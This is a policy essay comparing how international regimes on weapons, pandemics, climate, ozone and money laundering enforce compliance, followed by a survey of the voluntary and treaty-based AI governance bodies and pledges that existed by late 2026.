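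The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins for hostile purposes. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the ban covers 189 countries but has no independent inspection body. A party that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate.

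The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the beginning. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no other government had the right to inspect the site. The programme stayed secret until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

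Some veterans of the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its offensive programme in 1969, but it had no inspectors' report to prove it.

Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol to fill the gap. The draft ran to about 200 pages and would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits and submit to investigations on request. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that it would not detect cheating and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a state can destroy a small stock and regrow it within weeks. Supporters answered that declarations would at least make a programme the size of Biopreparat much harder to hide. The other governments did not go ahead without the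 United States.

The lack of inspectors also hurts states that are falsely accused. In 2022 Russia became the first party to use the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint procedure, alleging that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were working on weapons. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favor, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Few governments believed the charge, but no neutral body could inspect the laboratories and dismiss it.

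A working group has been trying since 2023 to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the August session made progress on a body to review new science but left states divided over controls on transferring materials and technology. The group then had only five negotiating days left to finish its report for a review conference in 2027. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that when the group met again on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still has no way to verify compliance.

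No government today openly claims to have biological weapons. This may be partly because of the Biological Weapons Convention, and partly because germs are slow, unpredictable weapons that can infect the army using them. The US State Department has said for several years that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes, but the convention provides no way to verify this.

### The Pandemic Agreement: a promise not to give orders

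The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Article 22.2 gives the organisation's staff no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies (WHO, 2025). It also rules out the orders that critics feared, including travel bans, vaccine mandates and lockdowns.

Parties to the pandemic treaty take on legal duties, such as writing a national pandemic plan and reporting on their progress. But the mechanism that will review those reports must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive", and its recommendations will not be binding. Negotiators removed the word "compliance" from the text, according to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* (Deol, Hannon and colleagues, 2025).

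The disclaimer was a response to a political campaign by opponents in several countries, who had claimed that the WHO would take control of national health policy. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that a draft of April 2024 retained the clause as part of an effort to counter such claims. In a rebuttal published by Think Global Health, legal scholars who had advised the WHO's leadership denied, among other things, a British newspaper's claim that a fifth of the country's vaccines would be seized under the agreement. The draft applied only to manufacturers that chose to use samples or genetic data from a shared system.

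The clause changed little in law, because no other article gave the WHO power to order a lockdown. It probably did not make adoption easier, since negotiators already had it in 2024 and still missed that year's deadline. While the talks were stuck, The BMJ blamed leaders' lack of commitment more than disinformation.

A dispute over technology transfer nearly caused the final round to fail. Some governments wanted it to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted ways to compel companies to share their know-how. A footnote defining "as mutually agreed" ended the deadlock (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025, *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*). Its key words were "willingly undertaken" (Habibi and Phelan, 2025, *Building the Ship while Sailing*). The United States had stopped attending by then, and some observers thought its absence had helped.

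Slovakia still forced a vote, and its prime minister said the agreement violated national sovereignty. The vote was 124 in favour and none against, with 11 abstentions. Italy abstained and also cited sovereignty. The old claims returned after the vote, and Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who had helped with the drafting, told AAP FactCheck that they were "a malicious fiction" (*Pandemic Agreement falsehoods resurface following WHO vote*). The clause evidently did not persuade its intended audience. It may have given other governments an easy answer to their own critics, but nobody has measured that.

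The wish to avoid compulsion weakened the pandemic agreement's obligations. Villarreal (2025), in *Expanding the Core Foundations of Global Health Law through a Pandemic Agreement*, notes that earlier drafts required governments to publish information about the research they fund. The final text qualifies such duties with phrases like "subject to available resources". Habibi and Phelan reply that soft commitments can matter as much as firm ones, and cite the WHO's tobacco treaty, which gave rise to an active community of officials and campaigners despite its tentative wording.

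No state can sign or ratify the Pandemic Agreement until WHO members adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Under the agreed outline, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their production in a pandemic emergency for the WHO, half as a donation and half at affordable prices. Members missed their May 2026 deadline for settling the details. In November they reaffirmed a new target of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will then need sixty ratifications to enter into force.

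Enforcement is again an issue in the annex. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026) report in *WHA79* that developing countries want companies to sign legally binding contracts at the moment they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional bloc that spoke at the September talks brought up contracts. So governments that would not let the WHO give orders to states may let it hold companies to contracts.

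Even the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine permits such a contract, because the company agrees to it in return for the sample. But a company has little reason to sign if it can get the same sequence free from a public database. The United States has also left the WHO, and Villarreal notes that American companies have developed up to two thirds of new vaccines in past decades.

### Climate: penalties under Kyoto, publicity under Paris

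Climate negotiators first tried penalties and later tried an approach without them. The Kyoto Protocol limited industrialised countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012. If a country exceeded its limit, the enforcement branch of the protocol's compliance committee was to deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. The branch could also suspend countries from emissions trading, and it suspended Greece in April 2008 over flaws in its emissions records. Greece corrected them and was trading again by the end of the year.

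Under the Kyoto Protocol, Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. By 2009 they were about 17 per cent above it. In December 2011 the government gave a year's notice that it was leaving the protocol, and its environment minister said staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on other countries' allowances. The withdrawal took effect sixteen days before the end of the period in which Canada had to meet its target.

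The deduction might not have worked even if Canada had stayed, because it applied to a future target that a country could refuse to accept. Japan and Russia remained parties to the protocol but accepted no target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The countries with targets in that period produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions.

The 36 countries that took part fully in the first period all met their targets, nine of them by buying allowances or credits from abroad. It is unclear how much enforcement contributed, since the branch never had to impose the deduction. Several Eastern European countries had met their targets before the protocol existed because their heavy industry collapsed after 1990.

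The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each government write its own target. Under Article 15, a committee of twelve experts promotes compliance in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" manner. If a government fails to submit a pledge or a required report, the committee can open a case without that government's consent. It can talk with the government, suggest sources of help, recommend a plan or publish a finding that the pledge or report is missing. It cannot rule that a pledge is too weak or that a government has failed to meet it.

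Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, but many have been slow to make new pledges. Fewer than 20 of its 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for pledges covering the period to 2035, and only 64 had submitted one by the end of September. The agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that warming this century would reach 2.3 to 2.5 °C if governments fully carried out their pledges, and 2.8 °C under existing policies.

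The outlook for emissions has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. Their policies at the time implied a 16 per cent rise in emissions by 2030, and by 2023 the expected rise was 3 per cent. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper over the same years. The agreement may have encouraged some of the investment that lowered their prices, but Chinese industrial policy probably did more, and nobody can separate the two effects precisely.

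The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement imposed no penalties and let it choose its own target, so the absence of coercion was not enough to keep it in. But no other party had left by the time of the second withdrawal. The UN Environment Programme expected that withdrawal to add about 0.1 °C to its projection of global warming.

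### Chemical weapons: a right to inspect that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent that governments had declared. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

Under the convention, any party can demand a challenge inspection for undeclared weapons anywhere in another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, which gives these inspections a power that the nuclear inspectors lack. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment, negotiate what the inspectors see, and keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they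 arrive in the country.

In almost thirty years, no party has demanded a challenge inspection. A government that makes an accusation risks revealing its intelligence sources, and the accused can demand an inspection in return. Four days may be long enough to clean up a laboratory, and a team that then finds nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The procedure may have deterred some violations merely by existing, but nobody can measure how many.

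Britain had an obvious occasion to demand an inspection in Russia in 2018, after attackers used a Russian nerve agent against a former spy in Salisbury. It asked the OPCW to identify the substance but did not demand an inspection, and has relied on its own sanctions instead. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026), Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories in July 2026 over the Salisbury attack and the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

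Since 2000, the convention has also barred parties from trading with non-parties in a list of chemicals that have both military and industrial uses. The prospect of this ban helped persuade the United States to ratify, after its chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out for security reasons despite the ban.

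Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agent, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but it kept some back. In April 2020 investigators from the OPCW, the body that implements the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed Security Council sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

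The convention's members can suspend a state's rights without facing a veto. In April 2021 they did so for the first time, voting 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the OPCW. The Syrian government did not change its position, and full cooperation became possible only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Losing its OPCW vote mattered very little to a government fighting for survival. The threat of air strikes had achieved much more, though it too failed to make Syria give up all its chemical weapons.

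### Ozone: trade bans, money and substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 combined a penalty for staying out with a reward for joining. From 1990, parties could not import CFCs or the other listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-parties either. Parties later extended the import ban to products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these measures by showing that it met the protocol's limits, so the trade ban depended on a state's compliance rather than its membership.

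South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, first stayed out of the protocol but joined in 1992. China and India objected that rich countries had caused the damage and were now asking poorer ones to pay for expensive replacements. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, in addition to the ten more years the protocol already gave them to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion in projects.

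By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. The parties have ended about 99 per cent of their production and use of the listed chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Breaches of the Montreal Protocol mostly led to negotiation. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other parties restricted where it could sell them and supported financial help, and donors eventually paid to close the factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Publicity worked well in this case, though China had already accepted the ban and had little to gain by protecting a few foam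 manufacturers.

Substitutes explain a large part of this success. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, expected to sell the replacements. The US government also calculated that the health benefits to Americans alone far exceeded the cost of cutting CFCs, so it had reason to act whatever other countries did. These incentives support the enforcement school's doubts that the early cuts demanded much.

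The main substitute for CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was not yet on sale in quantity when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The prospect of a ban gave companies a reason to finish developing it. The availability of substitutes also does not explain why China and India refused to join until the parties offered money.

The fumigant methyl bromide is a rough test, because the protocol covered it with similar trade rules and the same fund, but farmers had no equally good replacement. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except for exempted uses. The United States obtained exemptions that year for about 37 per cent of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes, and took about another decade to phase out nearly all of them. The trade measures and the fund therefore seem to have determined which countries joined,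 while the price of substitutes had more influence on how fast members could give up a chemical.

### Money laundering: blacklisting states that never joined

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in 1989. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 "Recommendations" are not law. It has about 40 members but assesses some 200 countries and territories, most of which have no vote in it.

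In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 "non-cooperative" countries and territories, none of them members. It eventually listed 23 in total. Four of the original 15, including the Bahamas and Liechtenstein, came off the list within a year because they reformed. Myanmar was the last to come off, in 2006, but the FATF blacklisted it again in 2022 under a newer system.

That system has two lists. States on the "grey list" have agreed to correct weaknesses under FATF monitoring. The FATF asks all countries to make their banks apply extra checks to dealings with states on the blacklist (Iran, North Korea and Myanmar), and it calls for further countermeasures against Iran and North Korea.

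Private banks supply much of the pressure. They may demand more paperwork from customers in a grey-listed country, or stop serving them, because a mistake could bring a heavy fine from the bank's own regulator. The International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to make financing terrorism a crime.

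Pakistan was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 actions to get off it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into their laws and institutions, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but that many did not apply those laws effectively. A government facing a blacklist has a strong incentive to pass whatever laws the assessors will check, and some governments have used the new laws against charities and critics. Iran and North Korea, which other sanctions had already cut off from most foreign banks, have changed much less.

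The FATF formally does little more than advise and publish, which the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine allows. But it puts more economic pressure on many small states than any treaty body described above, under rules those states had no part in writing. If exclusion can count as coercion, a grey-listed country that loses banking services it had long relied on has a stronger claim to have been coerced than Syria did when it lost its vote. The FATF's design has still attracted interest, including from people who want countries to certify one another's AI regulation.

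### Comparing the regimes

| Regime | Strongest measure available | Result | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Complaint to the Security Council | Soviet programme stayed secret for more than 15 years | Germs are hard to inspect for under any rules |
| Pandemic Agreement | Non-binding recommendations | Not yet open for signature | Dispute over vaccines and contracts |
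| Kyoto Protocol | Cut in the next emissions allowance | Remaining members met their targets, and Canada left | Industrial collapse in Eastern Europe |
| Paris Agreement | Public finding that a document is missing | Nearly all states joined, with weak pledges | Cheaper solar power and batteries |
| Chemical weapons | Suspended rights, joint sanctions, referral to the UN | All declared stocks destroyed, but Syria hid some | Many armies no longer wanted the weapons |
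| Montreal Protocol | Trade ban on non-parties | All states joined, and about 99 per cent of the chemicals are gone | Substitutes and a small number of producers |
| FATF | Call for financial countermeasures | Many listed states changed their laws | Some needed foreign capital and might have reformed anyway |

Seven cases that differ in so many other ways cannot establish that more pressure produces better results, though the table might suggest it. Governments accepted trade bans for CFCs partly because they expected to manage without CFCs. They refused inspectors for biology partly because inspection would have been difficult and intrusive. As in the enforcement school's orchestra example, we cannot separate the effect of strong rules from the effect of an easy problem.

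Comparisons within a single regime are more reliable because fewer other factors vary. The pandemic talks failed in 2024 and succeeded in 2025 with the same kind of disclaimer in the text, so the disclaimer cannot explain the difference. Methyl bromide remained in use under much the same trade rules as CFCs, which suggests that substitutes mattered. Kyoto's enforcement branch got Greece to repair its records but could not keep Canada in the treaty, because leaving was cheaper than complying. Even these comparisons are imperfect. For example, the United States attended the pandemic talks in 2024 but not in 2025.

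A single case can still disprove a general claim. The American departures from the Paris Agreement show that removing penalties does not guarantee participation, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments may never use an inspection right they fought to obtain. The FATF shows that a body can put heavy pressure on states without binding powers. However, none of these regimes had to stop a state from taking a single irreversible step.

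## The voluntary AI bodies and pledges that exist

Outside the European Union, no international body in late 2026 can order a government or company to change what it does with AI. Existing arrangements depend on promises, reports and invitations. Nearly all would satisfy the strong form of the non-coercion doctrine, and most do less than it allows.

### What companies promised and what they did

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* summarises the commitments as continuous risk assessment, thresholds for acceptable risk and more transparency. The central promise, strict on paper, was that each company would set thresholds above which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it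 could not keep the risks below them. Each company also promised to publish its policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The commitments named no inspector and no consequence for a breach.

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI had released a draft in February and promised a final version within three months, but didn't release it until August. Companies that published late or not at all faced no consequences beyond some criticism in the press.

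Google's case shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public in March 2025 and published the first safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Companies had promised transparency, but the commitments set no deadline for publishing, so each side could defend its reading.

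Two other companies loosened the promises themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued. Neither change clearly broke the Seoul text, which lets companies write their own policies. Both fit the models of an AI race in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to do the same, and pledges made separately give companies little reason to expect that.

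The best numerical evidence concerns an earlier set of promises, which companies made to the White House in 2023. In 2025, a team led by Jennifer Wang scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was only a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on preventing theft of their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some of them may have had good security without disclosing it, since the team counted only public evidence. That is a weakness of both the scores and the pledges, because outsiders could not tell which companies were careful.

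The G7's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023, with eleven recommended actions such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a system for developers to report regularly on how they follow the code. Twenty organisations published answers that April, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They all answered a common set of questions, which makes their answers easier to compare than company blog posts, but the OECD does not audit the answers. Participation is voluntary, and the website does not list developers that choose not to answer.

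Political support for the process may be fading. Officials updated the reporting framework in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

Some of the same promises are now legally binding in particular jurisdictions. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The voluntary pledges probably made this law easier to write, because legislators could require what companies already said they were doing. A foreign government worried about a Californian model still cannot enforce the law.

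### Government testers who need an invitation

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced models. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed a network of these institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The first members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China.

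The network runs joint tests and compares methods, but it does not license models. Its members generally get access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues point out that nobody outside government could tell how these agreements would relate to the separate US framework for voluntary access to models before release.

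Testing by invitation can still produce useful information. Testers with good access may find a flaw that a treaty inspector with a limited mandate would miss, and a company has a commercial reason to want it found. The arrangement is weakest when a company expects bad results, because the company can limit access or delay the test. It also gives governments no right to test foreign models that worry them.

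### A binding convention that nobody had ratified

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has produced the only general AI treaty that places legal duties on its parties' own use of the technology. The *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius that September, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offer remedies to people harmed by AI systems, and consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

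The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, which build nearly all frontier models, Article 3 lets each state declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or address the risks through other suitable measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. A report by the European research project ENSURED describes these terms as a mixture of ambition and compromises made to reach consensus.

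Despite the compromises, the treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed and none had ratified, according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law. Two years is not unusually long for a treaty. Kyoto took more than seven, but it involved expensive cuts in emissions, whereas this convention requires little of European governments beyond what their own laws already do.

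If the convention takes effect, a party that neglects its duties will have to explain itself in reports to the other parties. The convention imposes no fines, and a party can leave on about three months' notice.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and the American vote

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that met in Geneva the following July. Resolution 79/325 limits both to non-military AI, and neither can adopt rules. The Scientific Panel's task is to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue's task is to discuss AI governance, and the chairs summarize the discussion at the end.

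The panel has 40 members. In Geneva its chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend any policy, saying this would politicise the evidence. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, and by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel is only allowed to assess evidence, so it is poorly placed to solve that problem.

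The United States opposed even this panel. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed its members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

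The panel is not allowed even to recommend a policy, so it controls nothing. The objection therefore makes more sense as a prediction than as a description. The nuclear inspectorate began with modest powers and gained more over the decades, and a government that expects AI bodies to do the same might prefer to resist them early. It might also not want the UN to decide which findings about American companies count as authoritative.

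The United States attended the Dialogue at the working level, and its delegate spoke about adoption and economic growth. All 193 member states had a seat, and the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called it the first time that all of them had gathered for a dedicated meeting on the subject. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first. A body that gives governments what they ask for may therefore spend most of its time on training and access to computers, which nobody needs to be compelled to accept.

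Magliveras concludes that these UN initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation. The only UN process in which governments are considering a treaty concerns autonomous weapons, and it moves slowly. According to the peace research institute SIPRI, governments asked a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument by consensus between 2024 and 2026, without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for ten days in 2025.

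### The organisation in Shanghai

China has taken a different route and founded a new body by treaty. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres present, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

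Eight more countries signed at the end of the month. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026) records that by 9 November the official count was 38 and China had become the first to approve ratification. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

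Magliveras goes through the treaty article by article. Its main terms are:

- **Scope.** Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI. Its functions are to match members' needs with suppliers, build skills, coordinate strategies and technical standards, encourage joint research and open-source work, and cooperate with the UN and other bodies.
- **Membership.** Article 10 opens it to every state and sets no criteria, although the Council, on which all members sit, must approve each application.
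- **Decisions.** Under Article 7 the Council needs two thirds of the members present and tries for consensus. If every effort fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide.
- **Leaving.** Article 17 lets a member withdraw on at least one year's written notice, and the member still owes whatever it had already incurred.

Those functions do not include inspecting data centres or judging whether members have kept their word. The treaty creates only a Council and a Secretariat, though the Council can add subsidiary bodies. Jianyun Huang, writing on Völkerrechtsblog eight days after the signing, wanted such an organisation to have binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and a facility for evaluating frontier models, but the signed text includes none of these among its functions.

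Huang also describes a gentler method that WAICO could copy while remaining voluntary. States that depart from an international aviation standard must report the difference to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Huang credits this duty, not sanctions, with the standards' near-universal adoption. However, airlines have a strong interest in flying to other countries, so the method may work less well for a laboratory that can do its most dangerous work at home.

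The voting rule matters more than one would expect from the organisation's mild functions. With 38 members, 26 make a quorum, and if all 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision. The text gives China no veto. Magliveras worries that if only three states have ratified, two could attend and a single vote could decide. That could happen only if the second state abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two thirds. He also thinks the Council might eventually issue legally binding principles. A member could then be bound by a rule it had opposed, and could not leave for a year.

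China's influence probably rests for now on what it can offer members. Members pay annual dues on a scale that follows the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the organisation may also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments with the Council's approval. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, observes that most members have limited technical capabilities and leaves open whether they will shape the organisation's standards or adopt Chinese ones. A government that gets its models, training and data centres through Shanghai would find it awkward to vote against its supplier, even though the treaty allows it.

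### The declarations of autumn 2026

The September call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), used firmer language than any of these bodies. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed it along with the president of the European Commission, and a version the Dutch government released the next day listed 21 countries. The signatories wanted companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

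The signatories did not promise to found such an institution, accept its inspectors or obey it. The text describes even "mandatory" testing as something companies should build into their own protocols. It was still a departure because it put verification on the agenda of heads of government.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among those that had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, nevertheless said the same week that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency.

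In early September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led standards, developed alongside government oversight, to avoid a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). The same month, news reports described a self-regulation agreement among AI companies at the White House. Such an agreement can include developers whose government refuses to join an international body. But it gives other governments no standing to complain, and a company that changes its mind can do what OpenAI and Anthropic did with their earlier policies.

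Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil society organisations. All of these governments except France had already signed the September call. Google and Meta are not on the list.

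The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. This would answer the main complaint about the Seoul pledges, that outsiders cannot compare what companies say about themselves.

They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. How much this adds depends on where a company is based. A French developer is already subject to European law, while an American one would be promising to follow federal standards for frontier models that the US government has so far kept voluntary. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

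### Who stays out

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Most it can ask | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | A published policy and self-imposed limits | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| Hiroshima reporting | 20 organisations in the first round | Answers to a questionnaire | Chinese developers |
| Network of AI institutes | 9 countries and the EU at its launch | Joint tests, with the developer's consent | China |
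| Council of Europe convention | No ratifications by August 2026 | Legal duties, with choices for private companies | China |
| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 members invited | Attendance | None |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Dues and coordination | United States, EU, Japan, India |
| September call | 21 countries and the European Commission | Exploring a new institution | United States, China, Britain, France |
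| Paris Call | 6 governments and 10 companies | Shared evaluation results | United States, China, Google, Meta |

The table seems at first to support the argument from participation, because the forum that requires only attendance includes every country, while the convention with legal duties has no parties. WAICO, which requires little, gathered 38 countries in less than four months. SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the first 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, although their share of population is closer to two fifths.

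But the obligations that come with joining explain only part of the pattern. The September call and the Paris Call required almost nothing of governments, yet neither of the two leading powers signed either one. The United States voted against a panel that cannot even give advice, so fear of penalties can hardly explain its vote. It is willing to sign declarations when it writes them. In June 2026 it and 34 other countries issued a joint statement on AI opportunity, and 24 signatories have joined Pax Silica, its non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. No G7 country has joined WAICO, though its requirements are no heavier. Who leads a body seems to matter at least as much as what it can require of its members.

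These groups demand little of their members, which has allowed some countries to join rival ones. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call, and Kazakhstan also belongs to Pax Silica. This is sensible diplomacy and keeps channels open between the camps. But it makes a signature weak evidence of what a government would do if two of these bodies made incompatible requests, for example if Shanghai and the network of institutes endorsed different safety tests.

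The states most willing to discuss verification have the least AI computing power to verify. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. The governments behind the September call share the remaining 10 per cent or so with Britain, France, Japan, India and every other country. They could still influence developers through access to their markets, particularly the European one, but they can offer little restraint of their own in exchange for restraint by others.

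Guterres warned about isolated pauses that nobody can verify, then asked on 23 November for a global framework within a year. None of the existing bodies could verify a pause. The institutes test finished or nearly finished models that developers choose to show them, and this testing would not reveal a secret training run. The UN panel works from existing research. The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year Guterres allowed, and its current mandate provides for no later sessions.

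## Proposals for an international AI agency, by how much they compel

Guterres's call for a global framework did not specify what kind of body should run it. Researchers, companies and campaigners had already published several designs. These range in how much they compel, from an agency that only advises to a standoff without any agency, in which rival powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. In general, authors accept more compulsion when they think a single holdout could do more damage.

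### An agency that only advises

In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. It would maintain a global evidence base and support common standards for safety tests and incident reports. It would also give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks and help them build up their regulators, but it would not license every model.

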